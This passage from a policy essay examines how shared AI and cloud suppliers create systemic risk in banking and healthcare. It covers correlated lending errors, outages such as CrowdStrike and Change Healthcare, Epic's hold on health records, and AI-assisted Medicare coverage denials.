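Adding a second supplier gives limited protection. If two suppliers serve five banks each and each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least five banks lose service is about 2 percent, because either supplier's failure is enough. The chance that all ten lose service falls to 1 in 10,000. Backups help more. Suppose all ten banks share a supplier with a 1 percent chance of failure, but each has a backup that works nine times out of ten, independently of the others. The chance that five or more banks lose service is then about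 1.6 in 100,000. This requires backups that don't run on the same cloud and can take ten banks' traffic in one morning. Separate backups may be hard to arrange where cloud services are as concentrated as Lewis Silkin reported for Britain.

### Outages in hospitals and banks

The two best-known recent cases date from 2024, and AI caused neither.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. The file required 21 input values but the software supplied only 20, so the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, cites a report by Canadian regulators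 that put the losses at about $5.4 billion. The insurance analysts Parametrix had given the same figure for direct losses at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, including about $1.9 billion in healthcare and $1.15 billion in banking.

Jeffrey Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned the networks of about 2,200 American hospitals from outside and found disrupted services at 759 of them. Some of those disruptions may have had other causes, since the researchers could not see which hospitals used CrowdStrike. The outage affected under 1 percent of the world's Windows machines. Even so, that figure is a poor guide to the effect on hospitals, because CrowdStrike's customers were mostly large organisations that many people relied on.

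The attack on Change Healthcare lasted much longer. Change, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. Criminals entered through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, and on 21 February 2024 they encrypted Change's systems. UnitedHealth disconnected those systems to contain the attack. Many hospitals could then neither send claims nor check patients' insurance cover, although their own computers still worked. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March, 94 percent reported financial damage and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. The attackers also took data on about 190 million people.

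A hospital couldn't have prevented this by securing its own network. Some hospitals had never chosen Change but were exposed because the insurers that paid them used it.

European customers have since abruptly lost access to AI models themselves. In June 2026 a US export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), described the episode in a speech reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. The provider restored the general-use model weeks later, but the other remained open only to organisations that the US administration had vetted. Every European customer lost the models for the same reason, so a second supplier in the same country might not have helped. Lagarde didn't report that any bank had to stop serving customers, so the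 episode is better evidence of shared exposure than of serious harm.

Most outages are much smaller. According to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026), the ECB traced about one fifth of euro zone banks' cyber incidents between January 2025 and September 2026 to outside providers. Malicious acts caused a relatively small share of the major incidents, and most of those did little damage. The ECB also thought large providers could make banks safer, because these providers often have privileged access to the AI models best suited to cyber defence and the staff to use them. This is the trade-off shown in the table above, with fewer failures overall but a higher chance of a very large one.

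### When every lender makes the same mistake

Now suppose all ten banks' systems work, but each bank wrongly rejects 10 percent of the creditworthy people who apply. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten banks reject a given creditworthy person who applies to each of them is 0.1 to the tenth power, or 1 in 10 billion. If the banks use the same model with the same cut-off, the chance is 1 in 10.

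If a million creditworthy people apply to all ten banks, and each bank wrongly refuses 10 percent of them, the banks issue a million wrongful refusals whether their errors are independent or come from a shared model. With independent errors, about 65 percent of applicants receive at least one refusal, but almost certainly everyone gets an offer from at least one bank. With a shared model, 900,000 people receive ten offers and 100,000 receive none. A bank that checks its own error rate would measure 10 percent in both cases.

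The banks don't need identical models for this to happen. Suppose every model misjudges the same 2 percent of applicants, perhaps people with irregular incomes, and each bank's other errors are independent. The chance of ten refusals is then about 2 percent, or 200 million times what it would be if all the errors were independent. With several lenders, the chance of being refused by all of them is roughly equal to the error rate they share.

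Algorithmic monoculture, the reliance of many firms on the same model, can do damage even when the shared model is better than what it replaces, as Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two employers hire from the same pool, one after the other. Each can rank the applicants with its own human assessor or with a common algorithm that is more accurate than either assessor. If both use the algorithm, the second employer hires the algorithm's next choice, whereas its own assessor would have taken a fresh look at the applicants the first employer passed over. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in some cases each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people overall if both used their own assessors.

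The result holds without any defect, outage or dishonest supplier. But it concerns the quality of the people hired, and the two employers always fill two jobs. A bank, by contrast, can lend to as many good applicants as it finds, so the theorem doesn't show how many people a shared lending model would exclude.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues compared how often every model failed the same person with how often that would happen if the models had the same error rates but failed independently. Models that shared training data were consistently more likely to fail the same people. The results for a shared foundation model were mixed because they depended heavily on how each user had adapted it. We therefore can't infer from a supplier's market share how correlated its customers' errors are. Two banks that adapt one foundation model differently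 may disagree more than two banks that train separate models on the same credit files.

More recent work finds that models from different companies also tend to make the same errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 language models on two sets of test questions and a CV-screening task. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models had neither in common. If that continues, the best models available to banks may also be the ones whose errors are most alike.

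The 60 percent figure doesn't apply directly to the lending example, because a loan decision has only two possible answers and two models that wrongly reject the same person always agree. The relevant measure is how often both models are wrong about the same person. Measuring that would require several lenders' decisions on the same applicants, which lenders seldom have reason to share.

Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* reports a related finding from a 2026 experiment by the economist Andrew Lo and colleagues. The researchers gave seven language models 64 scenarios about a stock, varying such things as its valuation and the analysts' consensus. The more capable a model was, the more alike its estimates were across scenarios. This is a different kind of uniformity, in which a single model's estimates change little when the facts change. An investor who spread money across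 many stocks on such a model's advice would still carry much of the risk.

Healthcare has an older example of one error repeated across a large population. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. It accurately predicted what both Black and white patients would cost. But the American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as less in need. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of extra-care recipients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

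The study used one hospital's records. The industry estimated that such tools covered about 200 million Americans a year, and other vendors also predicted costs, so a patient who moved to another hospital might well have met the same error. But a shared error is easier to repair than separate errors in each hospital's own algorithm, which someone would have to find and correct one by one. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, and it reduced the measured bias by 84 percent in a test on about 3.7 million insured patients.

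### AI in markets, and whether it follows the herd

In a market, a shared error can also move prices. If many funds use models that respond to bad news in the same way, the funds sell together, the price falls further, and the fall may set off more selling. Lagarde cited a warning about this from the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for risks to the EU's financial system. But she also cited a survey from this year in which only 5 percent of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades. Evidence about how AI affects markets therefore comes mostly from theory and simulations.

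In November 2026, the ECB published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), institutions that use AI for quite different purposes can still end up with the same risk. A bank that scores loans and a fund that picks shares might look unrelated to their supervisors, but if both rely on the same model, its failure would affect both. The paper added that a bank that has written all its own software can still lose money if the companies it lends to depend on one AI or cloud provider. It recommended that authorities collect better data on how firms use AI, supervise critical providers more closely and adapt market safeguards. The surveys it drew on used different definitions and populations, so their figures are not directly comparable.

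In a letter to the G20's finance ministers in August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, warned that the most advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks and so undermine confidence across the whole system, according to the FSB's summary (2026). The FSB's press release (2026) adds a call for resilience among critical outside providers. In this scenario attackers use AI, and an attack would do the most damage at a shared supplier. Like the Change Healthcare case, the letter supports the worry about outages, but it is not evidence that banks' models make the same mistakes.

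Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, offer the most developed theory. They work at the Federal Reserve, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They model a "fleet" of AI agents built on one foundation model and measure its risk by *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose that 10,000 banks each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, about 130 banks fail on average in the worst 1 percent of years. If a single shared fault causes all the failures, the figure is 10,000. As more banks are added, the worst-case *share* of failures falls toward 1 percent if the banks are independent, but stays at 100 percent if they all depend on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee call the loss that remains a floor that no amount of diversification removes.

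Two more mechanisms can make matters worse. A fault can spread from agent to agent, and if the agents are connected densely enough, it reaches much of the fleet. Agents may also defer to one another. If they defer more under stress, they start to move together even without a common fault. The paper concludes that monitoring can't remove the floor, and that regulators have to limit shared dependence on any one model beforehand.

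Much of this follows from the assumptions. A fleet with a common exposure has a common risk almost by definition. Monitoring fails in the model because Nagaraj and Lee assume that a review can't stop an irreversible action, so the conclusion doesn't cover a payment that a clerk can hold overnight or a loan refusal that a bank can reverse. The idea that agents defer more under stress is untested. The numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting the model to real data as the central open problem. A supervisor can learn from their work which quantities to measure, in particular how many actions are irreversible and how much of the risk is common, but not how large they are.

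An earlier experiment by Anne Hansen and the same Seung Jung Lee gave a more reassuring result. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models in place of people. Each trader receives a private, imperfect signal about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then decides. A trader herds by ignoring the private signal and following the crowd. According to figures given by Nagaraj and Lee, the models followed their own signal in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for people. *Cascades*, in which traders disregard their own information, occurred in 0 to 9 percent of cases, compared with about 20 percent among people. But Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd when herding was profitable by explicitly telling them to maximise profit.

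Hansen and Lee's experiment is evidence against the assumption that AI traders will herd, and if people herd more than AI does, replacing some of them could make bubbles rarer. But the experiment tested whether AI copies other traders, and it gave each trader a separate signal. In a monoculture, traders would not have separate signals. If the same model reads the same news for a thousand funds, they will sell together even if they never look at one another, so a low rate of copying is compatible with a high rate of shared error.

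Other simulations disagree about how language models affect market stability. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language models into an experimental market that tends to produce bubbles and crashes when people trade in it. Prices mostly stayed near the asset's fundamental value, and the models' final results were more alike than people's, so in that market less variety came with more stability. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models and found a wide range of behaviour. Markets that mixed different models could swing sharply without an outside shock, and profitable agents sometimes increased the volatility. If that result holds outside the laboratory, a regulator couldn't make markets safe merely by requiring funds to use different models.

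The type of algorithm also matters. In simulations described in the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), investors had to decide whether to withdraw their money before others did. Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which action pays best, coordinated closely and were prone to something like a bank run, in which they all rushed to redeem and all lost money. Language models rushed to redeem less often, but their behavior was hard to predict, which the ECB attributes to their differing predictions of what the others would do. These results make it difficult to predict whether AI will make markets more or less stable, let alone by how much.

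### Systemic risk that nobody controls

Sceptics can accept all the arithmetic above and still argue that the risk is ordinary systemic risk. Banks relied on common payment systems and the same few rating agencies long before they used language models. In an earlier ECB article, *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) discussed AI under familiar headings, such as operational risk, firms that are too big to fail, and herding. They suggested new measures only if concerns arose that existing regulation couldn't handle. The ESRB's *AI and systemic risk* (2025) likewise sets out the known sources of systemic risk, then examines which features of AI affect them and reviews the tools that regulators already have.

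The sceptics can add that these failures don't require anyone to hold or abuse power. CrowdStrike wasn't seeking anything from the hospitals whose computers crashed. Even a benevolent supplier, owned by its customers and charging them only its costs, could cause the same outage and spread the same error. Replacing a private monopoly with a public one would not change any number in the table.

This objection works against anyone who treats a shared outage as proof of concentrated power. Both 2024 outages also fail the working-as-intended test, because one began with a faulty file and the other with a crime and a missing safeguard. Perfect product safety would have prevented both. The outages pass the whole-and-parts test, but so did the bank runs of the 1930s.

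Correlated errors are harder to dismiss as ordinary harm. If a model that wrongly rejects 10 percent of good applicants is the most accurate anyone can build, there is no defect to repair and no careless bank to sue. Each bank can show that its model is better than the loan officers it replaced. Yet the people rejected by all ten banks are worse off than they would have been if the banks had used ten different, less accurate models. This harm passes both the perfect-remedy test and the whole-and-parts test. It is still a problem of systemic design rather than power, unless a supplier can stop its customers from using another model.

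A shared failure can nevertheless create new power. When claims were frozen in 2024, many doctors and hospitals had no income, and UnitedHealth lent them about $9 billion without interest. The loans kept practices open but left them in debt to a company that owns the country's largest health insurer, already paid many of their bills, and competes with them through its own clinics. In 2025 doctors told CNBC that the company was pressing them hard for repayment. UnitedHealth hadn't planned this, and a lender is entitled to repayment, but the practices had less bargaining power with the company after the outage.

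Governments can end up in a similar position. If a supplier's collapse would close every bank in a country, ministers will probably rescue it, and its managers know that when they negotiate. Leitner and colleagues warned that suppliers could become too big to fail in this way. That would give a supplier influence over the state rather than over borrowers or patients. For AI suppliers this is still a prediction, since no government has yet had to rescue one to keep its banks open.

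## Control over medical records and coverage decisions

British banks depend mainly on model developers and cloud firms, but in American healthcare, companies that dominated their markets before they used language models hold much of the power over records and coverage. The software company Epic Systems supplies the records system at many of the country's hospitals, and a few large insurers decide which treatments they will pay for. If Epic or an insurer switched to another developer's model, most hospitals and patients would still have to deal with the same records supplier or insurer.

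### Epic as gatekeeper

An electronic health record is the software hospital staff use to read a patient's history, order tests, prescribe drugs and write notes. TechTarget's *Epic controls 42% of the US EHR market* reports that Epic had 42.3 percent of the 2024 market among acute-care hospitals, ahead of Oracle Health with 22.9 percent and Meditech with 14.8 percent. Hospitals that use Epic tend to be large, so its software covers 55 percent of beds. The squares of those three market shares alone add up to about 2,530, so the market is highly concentrated by the American threshold of 1,800, whatever the other vendors' shares are.

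Suppose a startup sells an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The scribe works best if it can read the patient's earlier diagnoses and prescriptions, and put its draft where the doctor will check and sign it. Both steps go through the record system's APIs. A doctor with fifteen minutes per patient is unlikely to copy text between two programs, so the record vendor has a lot of influence over whether the scribe is usable.

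Epic's position also helps startups. A consultant told TechTarget that a connection built for one Epic hospital is about 90 percent reusable at the next, and Epic says more than 2,500 outside apps exchange data through its public APIs. But Epic also competes with firms that rely on those connections. In 2023 Abridge, which makes an AI scribe, became the first company to join an Epic programme that gave it access to over a third of US hospitals. Epic has since launched its own charting tool. Hospitals remain free to choose Abridge, as Epic points out, but Abridge now has to compete for them with the company whose software it works inside.

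One survey suggests that hospitals strongly favour Epic when they buy AI. *Redesign Health Study* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 71 percent of 112 executives called their organisations "Epic-first", and 78 percent wanted a startup to show a higher return than Epic's equivalent. However, every respondent worked at a health system that already used Epic, and Redesign Health, which published the survey, has a stake in the subject because it invests in health companies. The executives' reasons are also ambiguous. Half cited ease of integration, which may reflect Epic's control over how other products connect to its software, but 48 percent cited superior capabilities, which is a reason to choose Epic that doesn't depend on lock-in.

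### The sepsis model

An earlier Epic tool for predicting sepsis reached hundreds of hospitals before outsiders had published much evidence about it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt antibiotics can save the patient. The tool calculated each patient's risk from data in the medical record and alerted staff.

Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of them. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. When comparing a patient with sepsis to one without it, the model gave the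 patient with sepsis the higher score 63 percent of the time. Chance alone would give 50 percent, and Epic had reported between 76 and 83 percent.

Epic objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals do before they use the model. In 2022, Epic overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The study covered one hospital system and a version of the model that is now out of date, so it is weak evidence about Epic's current tools.

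A weak model is an ordinary product defect, and Epic responded by changing the product. The model's spread is what involves economic power, because hospitals could switch it on inside software they already owned. A startup with the same model would have had to persuade each hospital separately, and some would have asked for independent evidence.

### The antitrust cases against Epic

Particle Health, which sells insurers a platform for reviewing medical records in bulk, sued Epic in September 2024, accusing it of blocking data to keep Particle out of that market. A year later a federal judge allowed the main monopolisation claims to proceed and dismissed some others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law, so the ruling is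 not a finding against Epic. CureIS Healthcare filed a similar suit in May 2025.

Texas sued Epic Systems in December 2025, alleging that it charges large penalty fees to hospitals that try to use another company, and that leaving Epic is almost impossible once it holds a hospital's data (Bloomberg Law, *Epic Systems Targeted by Texas in Health Records Monopoly Suit*). The Sequoia Project's *Texas v. Epic Systems Corporation* lists the case as pending. In August 2026, *Exclusive-FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say* (Godoy, 2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how Epic grants or withholds access to data. No court is known to have decided whether any of these accusations is true.

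Epic denies them all and maintains that its hospital customers control access to the records. It can also point to the risk of misuse as a good reason for guarding those records. In January 2026, Epic and several health systems sued Health Gorilla, a company that connects others to national record-sharing networks, and some of its clients. According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the plaintiffs claim that these clients posed as care providers, obtained nearly 300,000 patients' records and marketed some of them to lawyers looking for people to represent. Health Gorilla denies the allegations, but one defendant admitted to improper sharing and settled.

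Refusing a company access to records can therefore protect patients, exclude a competitor, or do both. The evidence for the second premise is strong here, because one vendor has a large share and hospitals find it hard to leave. On the third premise, the cases allege that the vendor controls which software companies can reach hospitals. Particle also claimed that doctors at Epic hospitals went without information from cancer clinics that used its service. That would have affected patients, but Particle has not yet proved it.

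### How an insurer uses a model to decide

Insurers have more direct power over patients, because they can refuse to pay. The American Medical Association found that 95 percent of metropolitan health insurance markets are highly concentrated and that UnitedHealthcare is the largest insurer nationally (Hughes, 2026, *Just a handful of payers control US health insurance markets, AMA warns*). The association lobbies for doctors, who negotiate their fees with these insurers.

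Most of the evidence on AI and coverage comes from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. More than half of its members belong to *Medicare Advantage* plans, which private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a largely fixed amount for each member, so the insurer saves money when it refuses a treatment, whether or not the treatment is necessary. Members can usually change plans only at certain times of the year.

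Before many expensive treatments, the insurer requires *prior authorisation*, meaning that it must agree in advance to pay. Insurers automate this to different degrees, but a typical request goes through these steps:

1. The hospital sends the request with the patient's records.
2. Software checks whether the documents are complete and compares the records with the insurer's coverage criteria.
3. If they match, the insurer may approve the request at once. If not, a nurse looks at it and either approves it or passes it on.
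4. A doctor or another qualified clinician decides whether to deny it. Medicare requires this review before an insurer refuses care on medical grounds.

Insurers also use models to help decide when care should end. Suppose a woman enters a nursing facility after breaking her hip. A model compares her with earlier patients and predicts that she will need 17 days. Staff plan her discharge around that date, and as it approaches, a reviewer decides whether the insurer will keep paying. Even if the model is exactly right on average, half of the patients like her may need longer than 17 days, and an insurer that treated the prediction as a limit would stop paying for those patients too early. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use such predictions but must base the decision on the individual patient's condition.

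A patient who appeals a Medicare Advantage denial first asks the insurer to reconsider, and someone who was not involved in the original decision must review it. If the insurer still refuses, an independent reviewer takes the case, and later appeals can go to an administrative law judge and eventually a federal court. Patients can reach an independent reviewer faster when the insurer ends a stay that has already begun. Even when an appeal succeeds, the denial can delay care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, reports that an initial denial delayed the care by five to six days on average.

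### The Senate investigation and nH Predict

In October 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS denied post-acute care (nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay) far more often than other care between 2019 and 2022. The subcommittee had obtained data from the three companies, which together insured nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members, and reviewed more than 280,000 documents, according to the American Academy of Audiology's *AI and Algorithms Behind Surge in Medicare Advantage Care Denials*.

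UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7 to 22.7 percent over those years, and its rate for skilled nursing homes rose ninefold, according to a North Dakota Legislature document (2025) that describes the investigation. The subcommittee noted that this coincided with the company's use of nH Predict, a model that estimates how long a patient will need care. UnitedHealth had bought its developer, naviHealth, in 2020. The timing suggests that the model contributed to the increase, but any new instructions to the staff who used it could also have done so.

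A lawsuit over the same model, nH Predict, began in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle. His insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the model to deny care in breach of its own insurance agreements. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT had reported on internal documents that included a target for staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the model's prediction, or about four hours for a 17-day stay. If managers applied that target to each patient, they left almost no room for clinical judgement. They left more if they applied it to the average across many patients.

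UnitedHealth disputes this account. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool only guides planning and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

In February 2025 the judge let the breach-of-contract claims continue. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose information about how it built the model, whether it meant the model to replace doctors, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a September 2026 article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, described the case as moving towards class certification, which would let the families sue on behalf of everyone in their position. The court had not yet decided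 whether the model led to any wrongful denial. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

If the plaintiffs are right, UnitedHealth broke a promise about how it would make decisions, and a court can award damages for that. The case as they have framed it would be one of misuse, so it fails the perfect-remedy test. This reasoning does not cover the many patients who never find a lawyer or file an appeal.

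### What the appeals can and cannot show

The "90 percent error rate" that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were overturned. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, so the figure doesn't show how often the insurer was wrong about the rest.

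*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, examined requests to 19 insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 percent of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials.

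For every 10,000 requests, the insurers denied 1,200. Patients appealed 216 of these denials and won about 205 of the appeals. The other 995 denials stood, 984 of them because nobody appealed. In general, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of their appeals, the share of denials that stand is 1 − *ar*, which here is 1 − 0.18 × 0.95, or 83 percent. If patients had won all 216 appeals, 82 percent of denials would still have stood.

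The total number of wrongful denials depends on how many of the 984 cases that no one re-examined were wrongly denied. The table provisionally counts every reversal as a corrected mistake and the 11 unsuccessful appeals as rightly refused.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrongful denials that stood | Error rate among all denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 17% |
| 30% | 295 | 42% |
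| 95% | 935 | 95% |
| 100% | 984 | 99% |

The same appeal figures fit every row of the table. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true rate lower than 95 percent. But the frailest patients may be the least able to appeal, however strong their cases.

A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, either, because the hospital may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. KFF adds that an insurer may prefer to give in because a loss before the independent reviewer would lower its plan's public quality rating. Giving in costs the insurer little when few patients appeal. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. This could mean that almost all of those denials were mistakes, or that the company seldom thinks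 an appeal is worth contesting. In either case, patients who didn't appeal may have missed coverage that an appeal would have won them.

By contrast, insurers denied 54 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and reversed only 43 percent of the denials that patients appealed, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Individual insurers' reversal rates ranged from 14 to 86 percent. The inspector general's figures also don't show which denials involved AI. NaviHealth denied 14 percent of the nursing-facility requests it handled, compared with 11 percent for insurers that processed requests themselves, a modest gap that may reflect differences between the two groups of patients.

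### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot in six states, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). It covers selected services such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS had reason to look at these, as average Medicare spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

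In each state, one technology company uses AI to help handle the requests. A doctor can ask for approval before treatment or submit to a review after treatment but before payment. The company receives a share of the savings, which CMS calculates from "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to the Government Accountability Office, quoted in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A company that rejects more requests can therefore earn more. As safeguards, CMS requires a clinician to review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if an appeal succeeds.

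The second safeguard depends on someone appealing, which is risky under WISeR. A doctor can appeal only after performing the treatment and submitting a claim, according to DLA Piper (2026). To contest the refusal of a $20,000 treatment, a doctor must first provide it without knowing whether Medicare will pay. Resubmitting the request with better evidence is safer. But if the doctor gives up, there is no appeal to count, and the company may keep its share.

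Early results show that the pilot reduced treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent relative to the earlier level and the other services by 19.5 percent. Neprash said that they could not yet tell whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from that of the authorization requirement, because no state introduced the same requirement with human reviewers alone.

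Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites Washington Post reporting that reviewers in Texas at first approved about 62 percent of requests, and that the figure rose to 84 percent after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 58 percent of the requests that had initially failed (22 of every 38). This is evidence that human review did more than confirm the first result, at least in one state over a short period. Many patients whose requests were eventually approved still had to wait for the second review.

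Hanson reports that within three months of the pilot's launch, CMS had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denial. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the way CMS introduced the pilot, obtained these letters through a lawsuit. The EFF's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes an earlier batch of records as evidence of widespread delays and reports of harm to patients.

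WISeR is the closest match in healthcare to the third premise, because an AI supplier's decisions directly affect whether a patient gets treatment. But CMS assigned each supplier a state, so none of them needed a dominant product to gain this influence. CMS can also demand corrections or end the pilot.

### Denials before AI, and what AI makes cheaper

A sceptic can say that insurers refused to pay for care, and record vendors made it hard for hospitals to leave, long before either used AI. A high denial rate is also not a sign of AI, since people can refuse many requests without it. In 2024, two years before WISeR began, traditional Medicare denied 22.5 percent of the few prior authorization requests it required, while Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.7 percent of nearly 53 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *KFF*. Those requests concerned different services, so the comparison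 doesn't show that private insurers are more generous.

The best reply is that AI changes how often insurers can profitably use a power they already have. An insurer has a financial reason to review a request only when it expects to save more than the review costs. Suppose a scan costs $300, reviewers would deny 10 percent of requests, and 83 percent of those denials would stand, as in the nursing-facility figures. Reviewing then saves the insurer about $25 per request on average (0.10 × 0.83 × $300). If a nurse's review costs $40, the insurer loses money by checking and will probably pay for the scan without review. If software cuts the cost to $5, the insurer gains about $20 per request on average by checking them all. Over a million scans, that means 100,000 new denials, of which 83,000 stand, with no change in the insurer's criteria or legal powers.

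The denials help members if the scans were useless, because members save money and avoid needless procedures. But if the scans were necessary, the insurer has found a cheap way to refuse care it used to cover, and each refusal may be too small for a patient to fight.

A case against the insurer Cigna shows what such scale could look like. According to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at a rate of about one a second, and in October 2026 they asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people. If each of them had one denied claim, a doctor who spent ten minutes on every claim would need 500,000 hours. At the alleged rate, the work would take one doctor about 830 hours, or five months. The system matches procedures with diagnoses, which ordinary programs could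 do years before today's AI. The reply therefore applies to automation in general, and AI mainly extends automation to requests that someone once had to read.

The same savings could help patients. BenefitsPRO (2025) cites a McKinsey estimate that AI could automate between half and three quarters of the manual work in approving requests. More than 92 percent of Medicare Advantage requests end in approval, so software that approved the clear cases in minutes would spare millions of people a wait, if insurers didn't use it to look for more grounds to refuse. In June 2025 the major insurers pledged to make the process easier, partly with better technology. KFF says nobody can yet check whether they have done so, because insurers don't have to report requests and denials for each type of service. CMS expects to require those figures from 2027.

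AI could also make appeals easier, since a program that reads medical records for an insurer can also read them for a patient and draft the appeal letter. If patients appealed 60 percent of nursing-facility denials instead of 18 percent, and still won 95 percent of the time, the share of denials that stand would fall from 83 to 43 percent. The actual drop would be smaller, because patients with weaker cases would presumably win less often and insurers would have a reason to contest more appeals.

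## Accountability and unaccountable power

The argument's fourth premise is that people cannot hold the firms that control AI to account. A Medicare patient who loses a first appeal can take the insurer to an independent reviewer, but patients usually have nowhere to take a complaint about the company that wrote the insurer's software. Whether the premise is true depends on what accountability requires, and on whether it is enough to hold the bank or insurer to account instead.

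### The parts of accountability

The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a *forum*, such as a court, regulator or parliamentary committee. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose a penalty. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022) use this definition to ask who is accountable for a machine-learning system, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

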